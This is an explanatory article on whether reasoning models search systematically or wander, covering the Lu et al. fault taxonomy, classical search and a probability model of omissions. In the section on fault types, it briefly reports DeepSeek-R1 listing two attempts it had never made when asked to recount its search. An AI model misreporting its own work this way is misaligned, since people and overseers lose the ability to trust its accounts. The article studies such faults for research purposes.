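# Do reasoning models search systematically or wander? The claim and its evidence

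## Reasoning models, search and the claim that they wander

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Early examples were OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. The chain of thought often looks like search. The model tries an approach, stops at a word such as "wait", then goes back and tries another. Researchers disagree about how closely this resembles the orderly search of a classical algorithm, with some holding that training has taught the models to search and others that the models wander.

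### From prompting to training

Chains of thought predate reasoning models. Adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to a question could make an ordinary language model produce one, and this could greatly improve its answers. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give the example of (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x, evaluated at x = π. The expression simplifies to 1. GPT-4o and Claude, strong models of the time, never got it right when they had to answer immediately, but a model that writes out the cancellations can reach the answer easily.

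Algebra of this kind can be solved step by step without backtracking, and textbooks are full of worked examples to imitate. Xiang and colleagues argue that published solutions to harder problems don't show how anyone found them. They cite the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a rotating line that pivots from one point of a set to the next. Its solution takes a few sentences, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard constructions that didn't work, and those who succeeded had first experimented with the geometry. A language model's training data contains the short solution but hardly any of the failed attempts, so a model that imitates this data will tend to write something that resembles a finished solution, without trying ideas and abandoning them.

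Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, scored by a program, rather than on text to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a minimal version, which produced R1's forerunner, R1-Zero. For each training question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its own chain of thought, up to a limit of 32,768 tokens, later raised to 65,536. A program checked whether the final answer was right and whether the output had the required format. Training then made answers that scored above their group's average more likely, and those that scored below it less likely. The reward put no constraint on the reasoning before the final answer, so a habit such as double-checking or trying a second approach could spread if the chains that contained it ended in right answers more often.

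The chains grew longer as this training went on. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had reported something similar for o1, whose accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily with both more training and more time spent thinking. The model had also learned "to try a different approach when the current one isn't working". These results make it easy to hope that longer thinking means wider search, since a model that can write more has room to try more possibilities.

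### Search on one small puzzle

In the 24 game, we can say what wider search would consist of. The player receives four numbers between 1 and 13 and must make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them, using each number exactly once. For 12, 13, 2 and 8, one solution is 8 × (13 − 12 + 2).

A state is a position the solver can be in, here the collection of numbers still left to combine. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) sets the game up this way and defines a move as choosing two numbers and an operation. From the starting state {2, 8, 12, 13}, playing 13 − 12 replaces those two numbers with 1 and leaves {1, 2, 8}. Then 1 + 2 leaves {3, 8}, and 3 × 8 leaves {24}, the goal. The state space consists of all the states and the permitted moves between them. The search tree arranges the states a solver can reach from the start by the choices that lead to them.

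The puzzle starts with six possible pairs of numbers, and each pair has six possible results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), which makes 36 first moves. There are 18 moves from three numbers and six from two, so the tree has 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of three moves, or slightly fewer where a zero rules out a division. At ten tokens for each final calculation, a model could write out all of them in about 39,000 tokens, which is more than the first limit in DeepSeek's training and well under the second. A complete search would therefore fit into one long chain of thought if the model did not waste too much of the space.

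A single leftover number other than 24 is a dead end. A state with more numbers left is also a dead end if every permitted move leads to a state the solver has already explored. The solver must then backtrack, returning to an earlier state to try a different choice. Different routes can also lead to the same state. For example, 13 + 2 followed by 15 − 12 leaves {3, 8}, just as the first route did. To avoid repeating work, a solver can keep a visited set, a record of the states it has already examined.

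A heuristic is a rule of thumb for judging which states are worth exploring. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), a method that runs a language model inside a search program, used the model itself as the heuristic for the 24 game. The program asked the model to rate how likely each candidate step was to lead to 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and kept the best five candidates at each stage. In the present example, a step that leaves {3, 8} should be rated "sure" and one that leaves {2, 33} "impossible".

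Depth-first search follows one line to its end and then backs up to the nearest untried choice. Breadth-first search examines every state one move from the start, then every state two moves away, and so on. A random walk steps to a neighbouring state that chance selects, forward or back, and keeps no record. Suppose that both orderly procedures take the largest numbers first and try sum, difference, product and quotient in that order, leaving the reversed differences and quotients until last. Their opening steps, beside those of one possible random walk, are these:

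| Step | Depth-first search | Breadth-first search | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 + 12, leaving {2, 8, 25} | 13 + 12, leaving {2, 8, 25} | 12 + 8, leaving {2, 13, 20} |
| 2 | 25 + 8, leaving {2, 33} | 13 − 12, leaving {1, 2, 8} | 20 − 13, leaving {2, 7} |
| 3 | 33 + 2, leaving {35}, a dead end | 13 × 12, leaving {2, 8, 156} | back to {2, 13, 20} |
| 4 | back to {2, 33}; 33 − 2, leaving {31}, a dead end | 13 ÷ 12, leaving {2, 8, 13/12} | 20 − 13 again, leaving {2, 7} |
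| 5 | back to {2, 33}; 33 × 2, leaving {66}, a dead end | 12 − 13, leaving {−1, 2, 8} | 7 + 2, leaving {9}, a dead end |

No calculation that begins with 13 + 12 can reach 24 here. Depth-first search has to work through all 108 continuations of that move before it tries 13 − 12, which can lead to a solution. Breadth-first search reaches {1, 2, 8}, the result of 13 − 12, on its second step, but this saves little work because every solution takes exactly three moves and the search must first list all the states two moves deep. The random walk might solve the puzzle in three steps, or it might still be revisiting states after a thousand.

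### The claim

In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (May 2025), Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore dispute the hope that longer thinking brings wider search. They argue that the reasoning models of the day, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did not explore systematically, and that they missed candidate solutions, made up invalid ones and revisited states they had already explored. The paper defines an exploration as systematic if it makes only permitted moves, reaches a goal and contains no unnecessary state, and as wandering otherwise. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli grant that wandering can be good enough on an easy problem with a small solution space, but they worry that a wandering model could therefore do well on modest benchmarks and then fail abruptly once problems passed a certain size, with its chance of success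 falling exponentially as problems get deeper. The work also appeared as a position paper at a workshop of ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. That version, *Position*, calls for metrics and tools that assess the structure of the reasoning as well as the final output.

### Four meanings of "wandering"

The word covers several faults, and a model can have one of them without the others.

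The first is omission, in which the solver skips a part of the search tree that it had to examine. In the example, a solver might add 13 and 12, multiply them, and give up without subtracting one from the other. How much this matters depends on what else it tries, because 13 + 2 can also lead to {3, 8}. If the task is to list every solution, skipping any branch that contains one harms the result. A gap in the written working is evidence of omission only if the solver could not safely rule out the skipped part. A practised player would not bother to write down 13 × 12, and *Tree of Thoughts* deliberately discards all but five candidates.

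Revisiting means returning to an examined state without learning anything new from it. Backtracking also returns to an earlier state, but does so to take an untried branch. Lu and colleagues show a trace (the written chain of thought, read as a sequence of steps) in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet works on these same four numbers. It computes 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19, tries other combinations, and computes the same sum at least twice more before it gives the solution above.

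Whether a step counts as a revisit depends on how a state is defined. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) treats a state as a sequence of thoughts, not as a configuration of the world. Under that definition, 13 − 12 + 2 and 13 + 2 − 12 lead to two different states. If a state is defined only by the remaining numbers, both lead to {3, 8}, and the second calculation is a revisit. A study's count of revisits can therefore change with the definition, even for the same traces.

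Drift is a growing mismatch between the state a model writes down and the state its moves have produced. Suppose a solver plays 13 − 12 = 1 and then writes 12 × 2 = 24. The multiplication is correct, but the solver has already used the 12. Lu and colleagues describe a fault of this kind, in which a model keeps reasoning from an outdated state, and suggest that the models lack any organised way to manage working memory. Drift can cause the other faults, because a solver that tracks its current state incorrectly will also track what it has covered incorrectly.

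A solver can also search without guidance, with nothing to steer it towards the more promising branches. The depth-first search in the table made only legal moves and skipped nothing, but it still explored 108 continuations of a hopeless opening. Such a search could qualify as systematic under Lu and colleagues' definition, because eliminating dead ends counts as useful work, so poor guidance is a separate problem from being unsystematic. Lu and colleagues did notice that models sometimes dropped a promising line midway and started an unrelated one, which is a similar problem. They left it out of their list of failures because it is hard to define formally and to detect. *Thoughts Are All over the Place* calls frequent switching of this sort "underthinking".

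### The opposing view, and what could settle it

DeepSeek's researchers describe their results in nearly the opposite terms. *DeepSeek-R1* lists "systematic exploration of alternative solutions" among the strategies that R1-Zero developed in training, and stresses that nobody taught the model how to solve the problems. A survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *From System 1 to System 2*, likewise describes pursuing new hypotheses and alternative paths as a feature that distinguishes reasoning models from earlier ones.

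Xiang and colleagues go further and find signs of search in the behaviour that Lu and colleagues count as a fault. In a trace from o1, they observed steps that did not follow from the ones before, frequent returns to the same logical points, and repeated derivations. They argue that a model should produce this kind of text when it searches in context, meaning that it makes, criticises and revises several attempts within one chain of thought. On their account, the text turns abruptly when the model moves to another branch, and it repeats itself when two neighbouring branches differ in wording but hardly in content. They hypothesise that o1's training included examples of search, but they do not claim that it runs a tree search while it answers. Their evidence is thin because it comes from a close reading of successful traces on a single mathematics problem, but it shows that repetition alone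 is consistent with both search and wandering.

The view also has theoretical support. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, say that search-like reasoning emerges from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards that a program can check), and they ask when it beats a set of independent attempts. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, compare this training ("RLVR") with supervised fine-tuning ("SFT"), in which a model imitates worked solutions. Using a mathematical model, they argue that a reasoning model can learn efficient backtracking from a reward for the outcome but not from flawless examples. These arguments concern what training can produce, whereas Lu and colleagues (2025) made a claim about what particular models did, so both could be true.

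Final answers alone do not show whether a model searches systematically or wanders. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines reasoning as a search whose next step and stopping point depend on the intermediate states, and warns that shortcuts can produce the same outcomes as search. The answer 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) looks the same whether a model found it by trying every alternative, by luck or from memory.

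Researchers have therefore turned to studying the reasoning process. *ReJump* (2025) converts free-form reasoning into trees, including reasoning about the 24 game. *TsuGO* (2026) examines how models divide their effort among branches, using life-and-death problems from the board game Go, where a line of play works only if it survives the opponent's strongest reply. Other researchers track how often a model switches from one line of thought to another. Some try to change the behaviour by intervening in the reasoning, or by training models to recover from failed lines, as in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026).

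## What counts as systematic search, and why omissions matter more on deep problems

Grading a trace, and not just its final answer, requires a standard for a good trace. Lu and colleagues take theirs from classical search. They describe a problem as (S, T, s₀, G), where S is the set of states, T is the set of permitted moves between them, s₀ is the starting state and G is the set of goal states. For the 24 game with 12, 13, 2 and 8, s₀ is {2, 8, 12, 13} and G contains only {24}.

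A trace is a sequence of states that starts at s₀. Whether a state is a dead end can depend on what the solver has already done. For example, {2, 33} becomes a dead end only after the solver has explored all six of its results.

A systematic trace meets three conditions: validity (it makes only permitted moves), effectiveness (it reaches at least one goal) and necessity (it contains no unnecessary states). A state is necessary if it helps to reach a goal or rule out a dead end.

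The conditions apply to a finished trace. They don't cover the rule that produced the trace or the parts of the tree it left out.

### Eight ways to go wrong

Lu and colleagues sort the faults they observed into eight kinds, which fall into three groups: invalid exploration, unnecessary exploration and errors of evaluation.

Invalid exploration includes boundary violations, in which the solver goes outside the problem's limits. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had to count the letter "h" in a string of 80 characters. Counting from zero, the last position is 79, but the model continued to position 94, making up characters, and counted five h's instead of four. In a procedure omission, the solver skips a step that the task requires. Another small model trained on R1's outputs had to find the largest number in every run of five neighbours in a list of 30. It miscounted the list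 as 29 numbers, calculated that there would be 25 runs, and never looked at the 26th. In incorrect backtracking, the solver returns to the wrong point in the search. QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to list every arrangement of several 1s and a single 2. After writing the arrangement with the 2 at the end, it went back to the empty list instead of backing up one step at a time. It then wrote the arrangement with the 2 at the front, missing every arrangement in between.

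Unnecessary exploration has two forms. One is state revisitation, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated a sum in the 24 game and computed it again after solving the puzzle. The other is the infinite self-loop, in which a model repeats a block of failed attempts until it runs out of tokens, as QwQ-32B did on the same four numbers.

Errors of evaluation are mistakes in how the solver handles a state it has reached. State staleness, which causes what the previous section called drift, is reasoning from an outdated state. In one example, a model had to group seven points, A to G, by repeatedly merging the two closest clusters. It correctly merged A, B and G, then merged that cluster with C and E, but wrote the result as ABCE, omitting G, which later reappeared as a cluster of its own. An execution error is a wrong calculation or lookup within an otherwise sensible search. While factorising 177,750,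 a model divided 29,625 by 3, got 9,841.5 instead of 9,875, and decided that 3 was not a factor. An unfaithful conclusion contradicts or misreports the reasoning before it. After solving the 24 game, DeepSeek-R1 had to list its attempts and included two that it had not made during the search.

These examples show that the faults occur, but not how often, and four of the eight come from small models trained on R1's outputs. The categories also overlap. The factorising model later found the missing 3, when it was the only number left, but then omitted it from its final list of factors, so its transcript contains both an execution error and an unfaithful conclusion. A count of each kind of fault would depend on whether the counter recorded the first fault in a transcript, the worst one or all of them.

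Some of the faults don't correspond to any of the three conditions. The model that missed the 26th run made 25 steps, all of them permitted. An unfaithful conclusion can follow a systematic search. In the clustering example, the model lost track of G but still gave the right answer, two clusters with a distance of 13 between them, so a test of final answers would have marked it correct.

### The definition on a small tree

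A tree with seven states can show what the definition accepts and rejects. From the start state, s₀, a solver can move to A or B. A leads to A1 and A2, and B leads to B1 and B2. Only B1 is a goal.

Suppose a solver guesses B, then guesses B1. Both moves are legal, the trace reaches the goal, and it contains no wasted state, so it meets all three conditions. Yet the solver had no method, and on another attempt it might have guessed A and given up. Depth-first search also meets the conditions. It examines A, A1 and A2, backs up, and then goes through B to B1. A, A1 and A2 did not lead to the goal, but they helped rule out a dead end.

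If the token budget runs out just after A2, the trace contains no goal and so fails effectiveness, even though the solver has made no mistakes up to that point. A problem with no solution gives a similar result. If B1 is not a goal either, a depth-first search that examines all seven states and correctly reports that there is no solution still counts as wandering under the definition. Such problems occur in practice. For example, the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 1 can't make 24.

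Breadth-first search examines A, B, A1, A2 and then B1. If validity requires every state to follow from the one written just before it, this search breaks the rule at its second step, because no permitted move leads from A to B. Depth-first search would also break the rule whenever it backed up from a dead end. Lu and colleagues clearly don't intend that, since they fault QwQ-32B for backing up to the wrong point, not for backing up at all. A looser rule would require each new state to follow from some state already in the trace. Both searches would pass, but so would a model that jumps between branches, as long as it keeps track of them.

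Omissions are harder for the definition to handle. Suppose a solver always tries the first child of a state and never the second, except at s₀, where it tries both. It examines A, A1, B and B1, reaches the goal, and satisfies the definition if ruling out A1 counts as useful. If the goal were at A2 instead, the same solver would miss it. The definition detects an omission only when it keeps the solver from reaching the goal, so little wandering would be detected on a benchmark where the skipped branches seldom matter.

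Two of these problems are easy to fix. For an unsolvable puzzle, we could add "every possibility ruled out" to the goals, and for a task that requires every solution, we could make the complete list the goal. The lucky guess would still pass, because a single successful trace can't show what the model would have done on a different tree.

### "Systematic" and "complete" in planning

Research on automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, has used "systematic" for decades, in more than one sense. *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (McAllester and Rosenblatt, 1991) defines systematicity as never examining the same plan, or partial plan, more than once. It presents an algorithm that is sound, complete and systematic, so these are separate properties in the paper.

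Kambhampati, Knoblock and Yang (1995), in *Planning as refinement search*, define completeness and systematicity separately. Each node of their search tree stands for a set of candidates (complete potential solutions), and exploring the node divides that set among its children. A search is complete if, for every solution, some finite series of divisions leads to a node from which the program can pick that solution out. It is systematic if nodes in different branches never share a candidate. They complain that there was already "disagreement and confusion" among planning researchers over what systematicity was for.

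They also measure repetition with a redundancy factor, the average number of end nodes whose sets contain a given candidate. It equals the number of end nodes times the average size of their sets, divided by the number of candidates. In the 24 game, each of the 3,888 sequences of three moves is an end node containing a single expression. In a third of the sequences, or 1,296, the solver combines two of the original numbers and then combines the other two. To calculate (13 − 12) × (8 + 2), for instance, it can do the subtraction first or the addition first. Each of these expressions appears twice, so the 3,888 sequences contain only 3,240 different expressions (counting 13 − 12 + 2 and 13 + 2 − 12 as different). The redundancy factor is 3,888 ÷ 3,240 = 1.2. A solver that works through every sequence is complete, because it can't miss a solution, but it does a fifth more work than necessary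 and so isn't systematic in the planners' sense.

Real planning programs can have the same flaw. *Systematicity*, part of a paper on the planner Cassandra, describes the problem of disarming a bomb that could be in either of two packages. Cassandra can start with a plan to dunk the first package in water and then add a contingency for the second, or do the reverse. Both orders produce the same final plan, so Cassandra may examine it twice. The paper contrasts Cassandra with another planner, UCPOP, which never examines the same partial plan twice.

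In *2.2 Searching for Feasible Plans*, a section of his planning textbook, LaValle (2020) uses "systematic" to mean something closer to completeness. On a finite problem, a systematic algorithm visits every reachable state, so it can correctly report when no solution exists. On an infinite problem, it must find a solution in finite time if one exists, but may run forever otherwise. For example, on an infinite tiled floor, a search that keeps going in one direction never repeats a tile but leaves most of the floor unexplored, while one that spreads outward in waves eventually reaches every tile.

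LaValle adds that on a finite problem, avoiding repeats is enough to make a search systematic. This holds for the algorithms he describes because they keep a queue of states that may still have unvisited next states, and LaValle's *2.2.1 General Forward Search* lets them report failure only when the queue is empty. A language model has no such rule and can stop whenever it writes an answer, so it can avoid every repeat and still leave half the tree unexplored.

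The table applies these ideas to the seven-state tree.

| Search | Lu and colleagues' definition | Examines any state twice? | Would the same method find a goal anywhere in the tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess, B then B1 | passes | no | no |
| Depth-first search that reaches B1 | passes | no | yes |
| Depth-first search stopped after A2 | fails | no | yes, with a larger budget |
| Full depth-first search, no goal present | fails | no | yes |
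| Breadth-first search | depends on the reading of validity | no | yes |
| Solver that skips A2 and B2 | passes if the goal is B1, fails if it is A2 | no | no |

The last column matters most for the worry about harder problems, but neither Lu and colleagues' definition nor avoiding repeats corresponds to it. Iterative deepening, a standard method that restarts from the top with a larger depth limit each time, repeats states on purpose. It would therefore fail a strict test of necessity, yet it still finds any goal that exists. Revisiting states wastes tokens, and a loop can waste all of them, but a solver with tokens to spare can still succeed. If it omits the only branch that leads to a goal, it can't succeed unless it returns to that branch.

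### How omissions add up

Lu and colleagues use a simple probability model to show why omissions do more harm as the search gets deeper. Suppose a solver searches a tree correctly, except that at each state it has a small chance of omitting a child it should explore. Let q be the probability that it makes no omission at a given state. Suppose also that an omission on the path to a goal means the solver can never reach that goal.

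To reach a goal at depth d, the solver has to get through d − 1 states without an omission. If the chance is the same at each state and does not depend on what happened before, the chance of getting through them all is q multiplied by itself d − 1 times, or q^(d−1). The chance of missing the goal is therefore 1 − q^(d−1). If there are m goals, and the solver misses each independently of the others, it misses all of them with probability (1 − q^(d−1))^m. The chance of reaching at least one is what remains:

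p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

Take a solver that gets 95% of its states right, so that q = 0.95. Its chances are as follows.

| Depth d | One goal (m = 1) | Eight goals (m = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.9997 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

With one goal, the chance of success falls from the start, halving about every 13.5 levels. With eight goals, the solver hardly ever fails at depth 10 and still does well at depth 30, but it fails two times in three at depth 60. Adding goals delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Once q^(d−1) is small, p is roughly m × q^(d−1), so doubling the number of goals makes up for only about 13.5 more levels of depth.

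Because of this plateau, a benchmark could easily hide a large difference between solvers. Consider a second solver with q = 0.99, which omits a child at one state in a hundred instead of one in twenty. On a thousand problems of depth 10 with eight goals each, we would expect the weaker solver to fail on less than one problem and the stronger to fail on none, so both would score about 100%. At depth 60, the stronger solver succeeds 99.8% of the time and the weaker one 33% of the time. The weaker solver omits children at the same rate at both depths, but on the shallow problems it almost always reaches at least one of the eight goals anyway.

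Making the problems somewhat harder might not reveal it either. Doubling the depth from 10 to 20 would lower the weaker solver's score from nearly 100% to 98%, and a tester might reasonably conclude that depth made little difference. A better test would use problems with a single solution, or require every solution and measure coverage, the share of them that the model finds.

### How far the formula holds

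The value of 0.95 is an illustration, not a measurement from a model. The formula also relies on several simplifications, some of which overstate the solver's performance and some of which understate it.

The formula's most serious simplification is that it treats the goals as independent. Goals in a tree share ancestors, and a solver that omits a shared ancestor loses every goal below it. Suppose that each state has two children, that the solver has an independent 5% chance of omitting each child, and that there are eight goals at depth 30. If all eight lie below a single state three levels from the bottom, they share 26 of the 29 opportunities for a fatal omission. The chance of reaching at least one is then about 0.26, barely better than the 0.23 for a single goal and far below the formula's 0.87. If the goals are spread as widely as the tree allows, so that their paths separate within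 the first three moves, the chance is 0.86. The formula is therefore nearly right for scattered goals but far too high for clustered ones. Shared ancestors can only lower the chance, so under its other assumptions the formula gives an upper limit.

Clusters are common in practice. In the 24 game, for example, the two routes to {3, 8} both finish with 3 × 8, so a solver that never tries that product misses both solutions.

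The assumption that a solver never returns to an omitted branch, by contrast, makes the estimate too pessimistic. Reasoning models often write that they will check their work, and sometimes they find what they missed. If a solver later recovers half of its omissions, the chance of losing the goal at each state falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of reaching a single goal at depth 30 rises from 0.23 to 0.48. This complicates the case against revisiting. Revisiting a branch is wasteful if the first search of it was sound, but a solver that omits things has good reason to do it, and there is no way to tell beforehand which visits will be unnecessary.

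The formula also assumes that every omission removes a child that leads to the goal. If each state has two children and only one leads to the goal, a random omission removes that one only half the time. The chance of a fatal omission is again 2.5%, and the chance of success at depth 30 is again 0.48. With more children, a single random omission is less likely to be fatal. But omissions needn't be random. A good player loses nothing by skipping 13 × 12, but skipping moves that look unpromising can be fatal on 3, 3, 8 and 8, where the solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A solver that always avoids fractions will miss it however many attempts it makes, and an average omission rate would not show this.

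The exponent is a smaller problem. If depth means the number of moves from the start, a goal at depth d requires d choices, so the exponent should be d. The formula's d − 1 is right if depth counts the levels of the tree, including the start. At depth 30 the choice hardly matters, since the two exponents give 0.21 and 0.23. The gap is wider on a shallow problem like the 24 game, which takes three moves, where they give 0.86 and 0.90.

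The value of q is also unlikely to stay constant. It could rise towards the bottom of a tree that narrows, such as the 24 game's, or fall as the trace grows longer and the model has more to keep track of. If q falls, the chance of success would fall faster than the formula predicts.

For a single goal, the central conclusion still holds. The chance of success declines at least exponentially with depth as long as the chance of losing the goal at each level stays above some fixed positive amount. Recovery, harmless omissions and good judgement can slow the decline considerably, but they stop it only if they bring the risk at each level towards zero. The formula's prediction for coverage also holds if omitted branches stay lost. With m goals at the same depth, the average share that a solver reaches is q^(d−1), whether or not the goals share ancestors, because averages add up the same way even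 when events are dependent. At q = 0.95, that is 63% of the goals at depth 10 and 23% at depth 30. The long plateau for problems with several solutions is less certain because it depends on where the solutions lie.

An exponential decline doesn't show that a model carelessly omits branches, however, because a faultless solver with a limited budget declines too. If each state has two children, a tree of depth 10 has 1,024 end states. A solver that checks 1,000 of them without repeats will find a single randomly placed goal 98% of the time. At depth 20 there are more than a million end states, and the same solver's chance falls to about one in a thousand, a far steeper decline than the one in the table.

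The formula is most useful for long tasks with little or no branching, such as counting the letters in a string, where the budget is not the obstacle. A solver that mishandled one character in twenty would get through an 80-character string without a mistake less than 2% of the time, even though a complete and correct trace would fit easily within its budget. On a task with a wide search tree, a falling score could mean that the model skipped branches, repeated itself or ran out of budget, and we can only tell which by reading the trace.

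## Classical search algorithms, with and without a record of visited states

Many classical search algorithms use a queue of unfinished states, as described in the previous section. In LaValle's *General Forward Search*, the program removes a state from the queue and stops if it is a goal. Otherwise, it tries every permitted move from that state and adds any unvisited states it reaches to the queue. LaValle calls a state alive while it is in the queue and dead once it has no unvisited next states.

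The algorithms differ mainly in how they order the queue. Breadth-first search takes the state added earliest, and depth-first search takes the one added most recently. A* (pronounced "A star") takes the state with the lowest estimated total path length, which is the length of the path so far plus a heuristic estimate of the length remaining. Suppose one state is 4 moves from the start and seems to need 6 more, while another is 7 moves from the start and seems to need 2. A* takes the second because its estimated total is 9 moves rather than 10. If the estimates are never too high, the first solution A* finds is a shortest one. That guarantee doesn't help in the 24 game, because every solution takes exactly three moves.

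Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers first developed for playing games, uses sampling to decide where to look. Each round goes down the tree to a promising state, adds a new state below it and estimates how good that state is, often by playing on at random to the end. It then updates a visit count and an average result for every state on the path. A common rule for choosing among the children of a state is to take the one with the highest value of

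average result + √(ln N ÷ n),

where N is the number of visits to the parent and n the number of visits to the child. If one child has averaged 0.6 over 90 visits and its sibling 0.5 over 10, their scores are 0.83 and 1.18. The search therefore goes to the sibling, which looks worse but has had far fewer trials. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, consider the method well suited to language models, because it can work with noisy judgements or with a score that arrives only at the end.

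| Method | What it stores | Which state comes next | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | at least one whole level of the tree | the one that has waited longest | a solution with the fewest moves, if one exists |
| Depth-first search | the current path and its untried branches | the newest | a solution, if one exists and the tree is finite |
| A* | the states reached so far, with their costs | the one with the lowest estimated total cost | a cheapest solution, if the estimates are never too high |
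| Monte Carlo tree search | the tree so far, with a count and an average for each state | the one with the best mix of good results and few visits | nothing after a fixed number of rounds |
| Random walk | the current state | a random neighbour | nothing after a fixed number of steps |
| Chain of thought | the text so far | whatever the model writes next | nothing |

Breadth-first search needs far more memory than depth-first search. The lecture slides *Uninformed Search* (Tinelli, 2018) estimate the time and memory breadth-first search needs on a tree with ten children per state, assuming each state takes a millisecond and 100 bytes. Searching to depth 8 takes 31 hours and 11 gigabytes. Depth-first search to the same depth stores only the children along one path, about 80 states or 8 kilobytes.

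A program that stores only the current path saves memory, but it can't tell when two paths lead to the same state. *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* (Korf, 1985) gives an example in which each state has two moves and both lead to the same next state. After 20 steps there are 21 states but more than a million paths, and depth-first search may follow all of them.

### What a context window can hold

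A language model's context window is the text it can draw on at one time, including its own chain of thought. Everything the model has written stays available until the window is full, so in principle the text could hold any of the records in the table, but some are too big in practice. At ten tokens per state, a list of the 648 positions that two moves can produce in the 24 game would take about 6,500 tokens, a tenth of the longer limit in DeepSeek's training. But in a tree with ten children per state, the fifth level alone has 100,000 states and would take a million tokens to list, while the path to any one of them would take about 50.

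For a reasoning model, finding a state in the record is harder than storing it. A program can keep its visited states in a hash table, which finds an exact match quickly however many states it contains. A model has to find the match in its own prose, where {3, 8} might appear as "8 and 3 left", or only as 13 + 2 − 12 with no mention of the 8. It also has to work out which states are left to explore, because a written list of untried moves doesn't get shorter when the model tries one.

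Depth-first search needs the least text, but a model using it often has to look far back in what it has written. In the 24 game with 12, 13, 2 and 8, a model that starts with 13 + 12 writes about a thousand tokens on the 108 continuations before it needs to know which opening move comes next. If it restated its current path on every line, as mathematicians do when they label a case "2(b)" in a long proof, it would only need to look at the previous line.

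Monte Carlo tree search is the most awkward to run in plain text. Its counts and averages change every round, and a model can't erase the old ones, so it would have to write the new figures further down and ignore the earlier ones. For mathematics and logic, Wei and colleagues list typical settings of 16 to 128 rounds and depths of 8 to 20. If every round ran to full depth, the search would require between 128 and 2,560 updates.

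Lu and colleagues suggest that models revisit states because they have no explicit visited set, because nothing in token-by-token generation penalises duplicates, and because they tend to notice repetition only in recent text. They attribute incorrect backtracking partly to the lack of a stack, the ordered list of unfinished states that a depth-first program keeps. They did not test these potential causes. Even without an explicit visited set, a model that could reliably find any earlier state in its context would have the equivalent of one. Experiments would need to measure whether models can do this.

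A classical program tries every permitted move from a state, so it can conclude that the state is a dead end. A language model usually proposes only a few moves, so even with perfect retrieval, it can't be sure that a state is a dead end after trying them all. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* notes that a model may propose different moves when a program asks it to expand the same state again. A second visit may therefore turn up a move that the first one missed.

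### The price of forgetting

When a lock has a single three-digit code, keeping no record of past guesses only about doubles the average number of tries needed to open it. Someone who guesses at random among the 1,000 candidates and forgets each guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance every time, and so needs 1,000 tries on average. Someone who never repeats a guess needs about 500, because the right code is equally likely to come anywhere in the order. If ten different codes opened the lock, the difference would nearly vanish, at 100 tries against 91.

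Trying every code is another matter. Without repeats it takes exactly 1,000 tries. With repeats, new codes become rarer and rarer. When k codes are left, the next new one takes 1,000 ÷ k tries on average, so the expected total is

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,500.

The last code alone accounts for 1,000 of those tries.

| | Without repeats | With repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Average tries to find the only working code | 500 | 1,000 |
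| Average tries to find one of ten working codes | 91 | 100 |
| Average tries to see all 1,000 codes | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| Chance of finding the only working code in 500 tries | 50% | 39% |
| Chance of finding it in 1,000 tries | 100% | 63% |

So forgetting past guesses adds little work when the task is to find one answer, but a lot when the task is to list every answer or prove that none exists. A guesser that keeps no record also can't tell when it has tried every code. If it only counts its guesses, it needs about 11,500 to be 99% sure that it has. Revisiting should therefore do less harm in the 24 game, which asks for one solution and often has several, than in a task that asks for every arrangement of a list.

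These figures assume that every guess is equally likely, so they probably underestimate the average number of tries a language model would need. Suppose a solver spreads 90% of its guesses evenly over 100 codes and the rest evenly over the other 900. On average, it needs 111 tries to find a particular code among the 100, and 9,000 to find a particular code among the 900.

The figures also assume that the solver can jump to any candidate. If the 1,000 codes were in a row and the solver could only step to a neighbour, a random walk from one end to the other would take about a million steps on average, compared with 999 for a direct walk. A loop like QwQ-32B's is worse, because extra tokens bring the solver no closer to a new state.

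The one advantage of forgetting is that it lets a solver recover from its mistakes. Suppose that each time a solver tries the right code, it has a 10% chance of not noticing that the lock has opened. A solver that tries each code once and then gives up will fail 10% of the time. The forgetful guesser needs 1,111 tries on average instead of 1,000, but it eventually succeeds because it keeps returning to the right code.

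A search can also avoid repeats without storing a visited set. Someone who tries the codes in order from 000 to 999 has to remember only the current one, since 417 on the dial means 000 to 416 are done. Depth-first search on a tree works the same way. If the program always tries moves in the same order, its current path shows which branches it has finished. This takes very little memory, but the solver must always keep track of its current position.

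### Repeating work on purpose

Iterative deepening repeats depth-first search with a larger depth limit each time, keeping nothing from the previous round. Korf shows that it finds a solution with the fewest moves, like breadth-first search, while storing only one path, like depth-first search. Korf traces its first documented use to a chess program, Chess 4.5.

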